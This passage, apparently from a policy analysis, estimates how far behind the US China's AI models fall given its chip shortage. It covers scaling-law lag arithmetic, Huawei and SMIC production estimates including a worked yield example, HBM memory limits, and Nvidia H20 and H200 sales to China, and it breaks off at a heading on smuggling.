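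The lag widens if R grows. If the follower's effective compute grows by a factor of h a year, and h is smaller than g, the lag lengthens each year by 1 − ln h / ln g years. There is some evidence that this is happening: China's share of the world's compute has fallen, according to Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's would then rise from about 25 to 100 in two years, doubling each year. If Huawei were China's only source of chips, the lag would eventually lengthen by two or three months a year. Imports, rentals and other Chinese chipmakers make it lengthen more slowly.

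Even if China could not add a single chip, its developers would still benefit from better methods, so their models would go on improving. If methods improved tenfold a year for everyone and the leader's training compute grew fivefold, China's lag would lengthen by about 5 months a year. If methods improved threefold, it would lengthen by about 7 months a year. This would be a severe handicap, but it would not put a ceiling on the capability China could eventually reach.

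China would face a true ceiling only if methods that work on its existing chips also stopped improving, or if some capability required a training run so large that no Chinese developer could finish it in a useful time. Harithas makes the second kind of claim, expecting that pooling chips will fail once a model needs millions of them. That claim holds as long as the number needed rises faster than China's supply and the savings from better methods combined.

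Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will make models' capabilities converge, even if the leaders keep increasing their compute exponentially faster than everyone else. Under the scaling law, with α at 0.093 and R at 10, the follower's removable loss is always 24% higher than the leader's, but the absolute difference shrinks as both sides improve. It halves each time both sides' effective compute grows about 1,700-fold, which takes two to three years if g is between 15 and 50.

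This is compatible with a steady lag, because a follower can stay eight months behind while the difference those eight months make gets smaller. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that a test score has a maximum, so a gap in scores must eventually close however fast the leader improves. But where AI systems compete directly, a small advantage can still decide the outcome. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of automated trading, in which the slightly faster system takes the profit.

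### Why a national shortage may not show in one model

RAND compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and has less capacity to try new products. Similarly, China can put enough of its chips into one training run to produce a competitive model, leaving the shortage to fall on its other uses of computing power.

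Training a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra, which had the largest training run on record, would occupy about 400,000 H100s for three months if they ran at 30% of peak speed. ChinaTalk estimates that China can use the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. In theory, China could therefore match that run with about a seventh of its computing power.

Those chips are hard to gather under one developer. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) calculated that Huawei's chips could in theory perform about 10²⁸ operations a year, some ten times what GPT-6 Astra's training took. They still judged the supply insufficient for a leading model, because dozens of Chinese developers shared the chips, much of the capacity went to serving users, and large clusters of Huawei chips had historically run well below their peak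 speed. Rented chips are also scattered across data centres in several countries.

A developer that concentrates its chips on final training runs has fewer left for experiments. OpenAI's final training runs took just under a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024. A rival with a tenth as much of this compute could have matched those runs only by giving up nearly all its experiments.

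How much that would set back its next model depends on whether research needs large experiments. An OpenAI researcher who helped to train GPT-4.5, quoted in the Epoch AI essay on software progress, said that many ideas work at small scale but fail at large scale, which suggests that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones. But Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that AI assistance has already roughly doubled the speed of research without computing power limiting it. He thinks this rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but that a shortage of compute could still slow research later.

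If one company receives the chips, its rivals have fewer to work with and fall further behind, and the country's progress depends on that company's research ideas. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can each train a frontier model at the same time, so the American lead does not depend on one developer.

The shortage also limits how much people can use the models. RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees and estimates that the United States could field about ten times as many as China, although its figures for the two countries' shares of capacity, 77% and 12%, imply a ratio closer to six. Two equally good models can therefore do very different amounts of work for their countries' economies. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms take in about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and revenue helps pay for the next generation of chips.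 Low prices and weaker demand could also explain some of that difference.

### Whether better methods can replace chips

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's success that clever methods can make up for missing chips. This is true for a developer that only wants to reach a fixed level of performance, because it needs fewer chips every year. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

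Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same improvement lets a developer with a given budget build a better model. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had introduced both ideas to describe methods that need less data. The performance effect also helps the leader, so a method that both sides adopt leaves R unchanged.

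GPT-3 shows both effects. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train it in 2020. Two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. But OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4, and after its release in 2023, a model at GPT-3's level was no longer at the frontier.

The same arithmetic applies to serving users. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore provided about 1.8 times as much capacity for running agents as it had a year earlier. Whoever has the most chips benefits most from this gain.

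To offset a tenfold shortage of chips, Chinese developers would need methods ten times as efficient as the American ones. Their methods would have to be a year ahead if efficiency improves tenfold a year, or two years ahead if it improves threefold. They would also have to keep those methods secret. At present the Americans benefit more from secrecy. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training data in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4's, whereas DeepSeek publishes its methods for anyone to use.

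Evidence also suggests that some methods work better for developers with more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, training small versions of each with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They then tested other well-known improvements by removing them from a transformer one at a time. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and their benefit hardly changed with scale.

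They extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023 and estimated that the innovations they considered had together made training about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both grow with compute, so developers with small budgets saw far less progress.

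Chinese developers use the transformer too, so it does not now give American developers an extra advantage. But a future method might help only with more compute than Chinese developers can get, and they might never discover its value if it looked useless in small experiments. The finding is also a reason to doubt high values of g. If growth in training compute produced part of the progress that researchers attribute to better methods, including that part in g counts the growth twice and makes the lag look too short. In the extreme case, g would be only the fivefold growth in compute, and a tenfold shortage of chips would mean a lag of 17 months instead of 7. A developer that could get no more chips would then reach a point where its models stopped improving.

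That extreme is unlikely. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed and modest amount of compute, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, and a developer with few chips can get all of it. Together with fivefold annual growth in compute, this gives a g of about 9.4, so a tenfold shortage means a lag of 12 months.

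Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones, which would favour the follower. They also think that research on model design has mattered mainly because it made more compute usable, which favours the leader. Their experiments and those of Gundlach and colleagues were all far below frontier scale. The 3,360-fold estimate relies on extrapolating the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude.

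### Where the theory is weakest

The scaling laws describe pretraining, but much recent progress came from later stages of training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration over a similar period on three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models.

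A chip shortage can matter less for a while after a new kind of training appears, because the leaders still use little compute on it and a follower can match them. This may help to explain how DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to come close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months. The advantage should fade as the leaders devote more of their compute to reinforcement learning. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the length of task AI systems can complete was growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. But nobody has published a scaling law for reinforcement learning that is as well tested as those for pretraining, and developers disclose too little about their spending on it for outsiders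 to estimate one.

The value of g may also have changed in 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research group METR, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Under the scaling law, a fall seven times as steep makes ln g about seven times as large, at least for pretraining. If Chinese developers could match that pace, the same shortage of chips would put them behind by about a seventh as many months. If the gains came from methods that OpenAI keeps secret, R has grown instead.

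In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong user gw offers a less dramatic reading, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep fall is a one-off. The length of the lag won't soon show which reading is right, because the lag compares current Chinese models with past American ones. American progress since February 2026 will affect it only as Chinese models approach the levels that American models have reached since then.

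Over a longer period, g may well fall. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading laboratories can outpace the market for now because they still use a minority of the world's chips, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. Once they use most of them, their growth will depend on total production. If g fell from 50 to 25 as a result, a tenfold shortage would cause a lag of nearly 9 months instead of 7.

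The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the follower has to repeat the leader's work. If published papers and recruits from the leader multiply the follower's effective compute by F, the lag becomes ln(R/F) / ln g. With R at 10 and g at 15, an F of 5 cuts the lag from 10 months to 3.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed to reach a known level of capability falls vary widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, another LessWrong post, suggests that it may fall 60-fold a year. One critic in the comments thought that estimate too high, but also thought the traditional figure of threefold a year too low. A Chinese developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and no new chips would catch up with a given American model in about 7 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one.

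Distillation accounts for some of this. The Epoch AI essay cites an early demonstration in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Unlike shared methods, distillation reduces R, because it gives the follower the access effect without giving the leader the performance effect. It works only while there is a stronger model to learn from, so the follower still needs its own chips and research to move ahead.

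## Production estimates: how many AI chips China can make

Analysts estimate China's output of AI chips stage by stage. They multiply the number of silicon wafers a factory processes each month by the number of dies, the separate pieces of silicon, that fit on a wafer, and by the yield, the share of dies that work. They then divide by the number of dies in each finished chip. They also calculate how many chips the available memory could supply. The smaller of these two results is the limit, and some of those chips then fail in packaging. To convert chips into computing power, analysts multiply by the performance of each chip, usually expressed as a fraction of an H100's.

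### A worked example

The Ascend 950DT, which Huawei planned to ship from late 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each and four stacks of HBM. About 143 such dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer.

A single defect can ruin a die, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, then:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Here A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit area. In its analysis of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on the 137-square-millimetre processor in one of Huawei's phones. At the same defect density, the yield would be 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die and 12% for an 800-square-millimetre die.

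Suppose that SMIC devotes 5,000 wafers a month to the 950DT and that 80% of the chips survive packaging. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026. If Huawei gets three-quarters of them, which is Epoch AI's assumption, the two limits are:

chips allowed by logic = 5,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2 million

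chips allowed by memory = 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 4 × 0.8 = 300,000

Huawei could finish only 300,000 chips. Each has about half the performance of an H100, so together they equal about 150,000 H100s. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matters:

| Change | Finished chips |
|---|---|
| None | 300,000 |
| Twice as many wafers | 300,000 |
| Yield of 50% instead of 35% | 300,000 |
| Twice as much HBM | 600,000 |
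| Plentiful ordinary memory in place of HBM | 1.2 million |

As long as HBM supply limits production, SMIC needs only about 1,250 wafers a month for this chip, and improving its yields would not increase output. Epoch AI's fuller model estimates that China will make about 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026. The model assumes that CXMT will reach the HBM capacity forecast for each year only at the end of that year, and that it takes five months to go from starting a wafer to finishing a chip. Together, these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

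### Printing small features with DUV

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print in a dense pattern is roughly:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide an angle of light the lens collects, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With a k of 0.28, they print lines and gaps each 40 nanometres wide, so the pattern repeats every 80 nanometres. The tightest wiring in a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. ("7-nanometre" is the name of a chip generation, not the size of any part of the chip.) EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print such wiring in one pass.

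SMIC relies on multipatterning for its densest layers, which means forming each layer's pattern in several passes. Between passes, it etches, cleans and recoats the wafer, then aligns the next pattern to within a few nanometres. Small losses at each step compound. If 99% of dies survived each of 40 extra steps, only 67% would survive all of them.

Blablová and Rahman cite reported yields below 50% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process, compared with 90% for TSMC's. At a yield of 45%, the wafer cost per working die is twice what it would be at 90%, and the extra steps make each wafer more expensive and slower to produce. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into packaged Ascend chips, whereas TSMC needs about three for similar processes. SMIC's engineers therefore wait longer to find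 out whether a change has improved the yield.

Huawei has responded by making its dies smaller. The Ascend 910C, its main AI chip of 2025, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. At the defect density in the example, a wafer yields about 14 working dies of that size, or 50 of the smaller dies used in the 910C's successor, the Ascend 950. The switch more than doubles the area of working silicon per wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the change, since many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. In *The $100 Billion Question*, TechInsights also describes small dies, joined by advanced packaging, as China's way to reach reasonable yields and large volumes. The drawback is that the 950 performs fewer operations per second than the 910C.

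SMIC's latest process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

A Chinese EUV machine would remove this limit, but Epoch AI doubts that China will have one in use before 2030. Even a working prototype would need much more development. ASML shipped its first research machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not begin volume production with EUV until about 2019.

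### SMIC, Huawei's plants and CXMT

SMIC makes mostly older kinds of chip. Its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about 490,000 wafers of 300 millimetres a month, according to figures compiled by AnySilicon. It was using 93.7% of that capacity, according to TrendForce's *China's Top Two Foundries Hit Capacity Crunch* (2026).

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ widely. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or better by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and called this conservative. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gave fewer than 20,000 for all of China in February 2026, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. The bank UBS, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by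 5x in two years*, put China's capacity at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers, even including the much older 28-nanometre generation. Part of the difference may be that SemiAnalysis estimates what the machines could process, while Nikkei reports what the factories produce.

The lower figure would leave few wafers to spare. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) reports that Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with its Kirin processors since 2023. SMIC also makes these processors, which would have taken nearly 9,000 wafers a month if they were all the size of the phone processor in the example. The million or so Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take about 4,400 more a month. If Nikkei is right, China is close to a wafer shortage on top of its memory shortage.

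Huawei is also building its own plants. Patel and colleagues report that its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The Financial Times, cited by TrendForce (2025), reported that one plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of 2025 and two more in 2026. It said the three plants together could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines. These plants probably added little to production in 2026. In February, Nikkei reported that two companies linked to Huawei, PengXinWei and Dongguan Guangmao, were still building pilot lines.

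The controls leave these factories some room to grow. Patel and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still buy ASML's NXT:1980 machines, which can make 7-nanometre chips. Japan and the Netherlands have often followed new American restrictions months late or not at all, which has given Chinese companies time to stock up.

Memory is harder to make because an HBM stack has eight or more memory dies joined by thousands of vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin it. If each layer had a 95% chance of working, only 66% of eight-layer stacks would work. CXMT had little experience making these stacks when the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. In SemiAnalysis's later figures, which Epoch AI uses, the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. The 2026 figure is under a tenth of CXMT's total capacity,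 so the company has plenty of wafers but lacks enough equipment and practice to turn them into working stacks.

Chinese companies have so far relied on a stockpile of foreign HBM. Patel and colleagues calculate that the companies obtained 13 million stacks, 7 million of them from Samsung in the month between the restriction's announcement and its enforcement. The 13 million stacks were enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

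### The estimates for 2025 and 2026

The best-known comparison with Nvidia is McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. It multiplies the performance figures on each company's published roadmap by the number of chips the company might make. Even if Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the computing power it produced would be about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei's share falls even though its production at least doubles each year, because McGuire expects Nvidia to make 50% more chips each year and each new generation to be much more powerful. McGuire was arguing against selling the H200 to China, but he chose assumptions that favour Huawei. If Huawei made half as many chips, which he considered more realistic, its share would be under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

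Epoch AI's central estimate for 2026 is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. That also puts Huawei's share just under 4%, and the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range is 6%. But McGuire's generous case gives both companies more computing power, with Huawei's 2 million chips equal to about 1.3 million H100s.

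| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, cited by McGuire | Chinese AI chips | 200,000 | no figure |
| McGuire, median case | Ascend chips | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, generous case | Ascend chips | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Ascend chips | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 using only Chinese HBM |
| Epoch AI | Ascend chips | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

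McGuire's generous assumption for 2025 now looks about right, although the agreement between Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for some of its data. Their 2026 figures differ because Patel and colleagues expected production to fall once the foreign memory ran out. Huawei avoided this by designing one version of its new chip, the 950PR, to work without HBM. It probably uses LPDDR, a slower kind of memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

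Epoch AI's total consists of 750,000 of these 950PRs, 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, and 320,000 950DTs (240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with smuggled HBM). So only 16% of the chips depend on Chinese HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory and judged it unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR reads its memory at half the speed of the 910C, and Huawei intends it mainly for processing users' prompts, which needs less memory speed than generating answers.

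Counting chips also overstates Huawei's growth. Given SemiAnalysis's mix of chip models, Huawei's 2025 output equals the computing power of about 550,000 H100s. By that measure, output rose about 60% in 2026, while the number of chips rose almost 90%.

Some higher figures count dies instead of chips, or assume that Huawei has enough memory. Bloomberg's report on Huawei's internal plans, carried in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, gave a 2026 figure of up to 1.6 million dies, including some already in stock. At two dies per chip, that is at most 800,000 chips. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die that China's factories could produce. This figure shows how much the memory shortage limits Huawei's output and is not a forecast.

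The evidence on how many AI chips Huawei made in 2026 is indirect. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that, according to Huawei in September, customers had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes" (large linked systems) built from the 910C, and the first supernodes built from the newer 950 chip were in commercial use. At 384 chips each, the 910C systems contain at least 384,000 chips. That fits the estimates of about a million 910Cs over two years, but also a much lower number.

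Huawei's expected revenue provides a check on the production estimates. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026. Divided among 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, well below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. Either the 950PR is far cheaper, Huawei keeps many chips for its own cloud, or it sold fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that production could not meet demand even within China, as Taiwan's SETN reported in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026). An estimate of 1 to 1.5 million chips for 2026 is therefore reasonable, though public information is not enough to narrow that range. Huawei also says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but that reflects Nvidia's lost sales as well as Huawei's growth.

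### Other Chinese designers

Besides Huawei, Chinese designers of AI chips include Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and Biren. Cambricon, a Beijing company whose products are popular with ByteDance, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*. The supercomputer maker Sugon has exhibited a system with 100,000 domestic processors, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) describes as China's first of that size.

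These companies add less to the national total than their plans suggest, because most of them need the same SMIC wafers and CXMT memory as Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its competitors grow. It estimates that Huawei currently accounts for about 80% of China's domestic AI computing power. If so, all Chinese designers together made the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2026, a little under 5% of Nvidia's output.

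### Huawei's chips and systems against Nvidia's

The table uses the American measure of total processing performance (TPP), calculated from the performance figures that Epoch AI and Blablová and Rahman give.

| Chip | Available from | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 15,800 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 54,000 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | late 2026 | 140,000 | 22 |
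| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 12,000 | 3.2 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 8,000 | 4 |

Nvidia's B300 does nearly seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's 950DT but reads its memory only twice as fast. Epoch AI assumes that the B300 costs about $40,000, twice as much as the 950DT. At those prices, the 950DT provides about a third as much arithmetic per dollar as the B300 and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. It is therefore much more competitive for generating text than for training.

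Huawei has moved the planned release of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward by three quarters to the start of 2027 (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The chip's announced performance is almost the same as that of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. If half of the 4 million chips in McGuire's generous case for 2027 were Ascend 960s, Huawei's output that year would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 2%.

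Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910C chips, can on paper perform about 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations a second as Nvidia's NVL72, which links 72 Blackwell chips. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 chips and performs 8 billion billion 8-bit operations a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. That is about as many as 4,000 Nvidia H100s. Training a model on the scale of GPT-6 Astra in three months would take about a hundred SuperPoDs, with more than 800,000 chips, even if they ran as efficiently as Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make little more than a million Ascend 950s in 2026, counting both versions.

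All 72 chips in an NVL72 can exchange data at full speed at once, but Huawei can't build such a network for the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips. It instead puts 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the system, and data moving between distant chips has to share the links between pods. The system works well only if software keeps most of the traffic local. Mixture-of-experts models suit it better than most, because they send many very small messages and can spread their parts over many chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well a full SuperPoD performs.

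Huawei had planned to link 15,488 Ascend 960 chips in the next version of its system, but in September it announced one with 4,096. Experts cited by SETN attribute the cut to limited chip production and HBM supply. Each 960 is about twice as powerful as a 950, so the new system has about the same total performance as the 8,192-chip system built on the 950.

### What cheap electricity can offset

Blablová and Rahman's figures show that a 910C does about half as much work per unit of electricity as Nvidia's B200. The 384 chips in a CloudMatrix draw about 270 kilowatts, compared with 72 kilowatts for 72 B200s, excluding cooling and networking. The optical links between Huawei's chips also use a lot of power. Huawei says new optical equipment will save more than 550 kilowatts in its 4,096-chip system, or about 134 watts per chip.

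China can afford the extra electricity that its less efficient chips use. Three 910Cs do roughly the work of one B200 and draw an extra 1,100 watts. Running them continuously for a year would add about $770 in electricity, assuming 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is little compared with the price of the chips. At 700 watts each, the 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 would need about 1 gigawatt, a tiny fraction of the generating capacity that China adds every year.

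Cheap power makes inefficient chips affordable to run, but China would still need two extra chips to match each B200, along with the wafers and memory to make them.

### Stacking logic

In its roadmap, Huawei promises four times the performance of the 950 by 2028, using processes with transistors only about 20% denser. Most of the gain must therefore come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Beyond that, Huawei plans to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. China has long experience in packaging and can still import many of the tools that bond the layers.

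Huawei introduced the technique in 2026 in a phone processor, where it reports a 54% gain in transistor density. AI chips are much harder to stack because they are bigger and hotter. At the defect density in the worked example, about half of two-die stacks would work if each die were the size of a phone processor, but only about 1% would work if each die were 800 square millimetres. Huawei doesn't plan to stack an Ascend chip until 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack AI chips in 2028, with much denser transistors.

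### Software

A chip's actual performance also depends on its software. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is CANN, which Blablová and Rahman describe as poorly documented and prone to bugs and crashes. On paper, a 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit performance, but in tests by DeepSeek it achieved about 60%. Comparisons based on TPP therefore probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform.

Software can have a larger effect than that. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia system produced nearly five times as much text per chip with one program for serving models as with another. Improving CANN could therefore give Huawei more useful computing power without more wafers. Huawei has published much of CANN's code and sent engineers to help Baidu, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek adapt their programs.

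Nvidia improved CUDA over many years with the help of leading AI labs, whose demanding programs exposed its faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese labs could do the same for Huawei's CANN, especially because the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to get the most out of each chip. But this has barely begun, and most Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

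## Sales, smuggling and rental records: the foreign chips Chinese firms use

Chinese developers buy foreign chips under licence, buy them through subsidiaries abroad, get them from smugglers, have foreign foundries make them, or rent them in other countries. Nvidia's reports to shareholders include its licensed sales, so outsiders know roughly how large those sales are. Estimates for the other four routes could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Most estimates express computing power in H100 equivalents.

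### Licensed sales: the H20 and the H200

Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's launch in 2024 and the American licence requirement of April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). An H20 does about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100, so these imports were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. These figures imply nearly 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each.

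After Washington allowed H20 sales to China again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. In August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s if the political obstacles went away (Fortune, 2025). It sold about $50 million worth the following quarter. Nvidia blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November earnings call.

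The H200 is a far better chip, but Beijing resisted it too. Washington approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 75,000 chips, according to *From Chips to LLMs* (Kumar and Sahu, 2026), for a total of 750,000. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million. But also in January, Beijing told customs agents to block H200 imports, and officials told companies not to buy the chips unless they had to. On 22 April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

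Beijing loosened the block in the summer, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Most of the licensed chips still had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Grunewald (2026) estimated in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had entered the mainland.

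Nvidia's reported sales appear too low for a stockpile of that size. The company sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, that would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost at least $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of the sales, or the people who spoke to Reuters may have given too high a figure. A plausible range for the number of chips in use on the mainland is from Grunewald's 40,000 to about 100,000.

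On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusal to admit the chips already in Hong Kong could explain it. Nvidia was also under pressure at home over smuggling. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Nvidia lost little revenue, since these sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion it earned from data centres that quarter.

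For most of 2026, Beijing did more than Washington to keep H200s out of China. If the figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, those chips have more than half the combined computing power of all the AI chips China made that year.

### Purchases by subsidiaries abroad

Foreign subsidiaries of some Chinese companies bought advanced chips between May 2025, when Washington abandoned the Diffusion Rule, and May 2026, when BIS reminded exporters that such sales needed a licence. A source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that the subsidiaries bought hundreds of thousands of chips, which is the only public figure (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole*). An Nvidia official said the 2026 guidance changed nothing for the company because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement by letter.

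The true number could be close to zero if Nvidia and resellers refused all such orders. Taken literally, "hundreds of thousands" means 200,000 to 900,000 chips. If all 900,000 were from the newer Blackwell generation, they would equal about 2 million H100s. One anonymous source is weak evidence for such a large number, and estimates of offshore rental probably also include some of these chips.

### How analysts estimate smuggling

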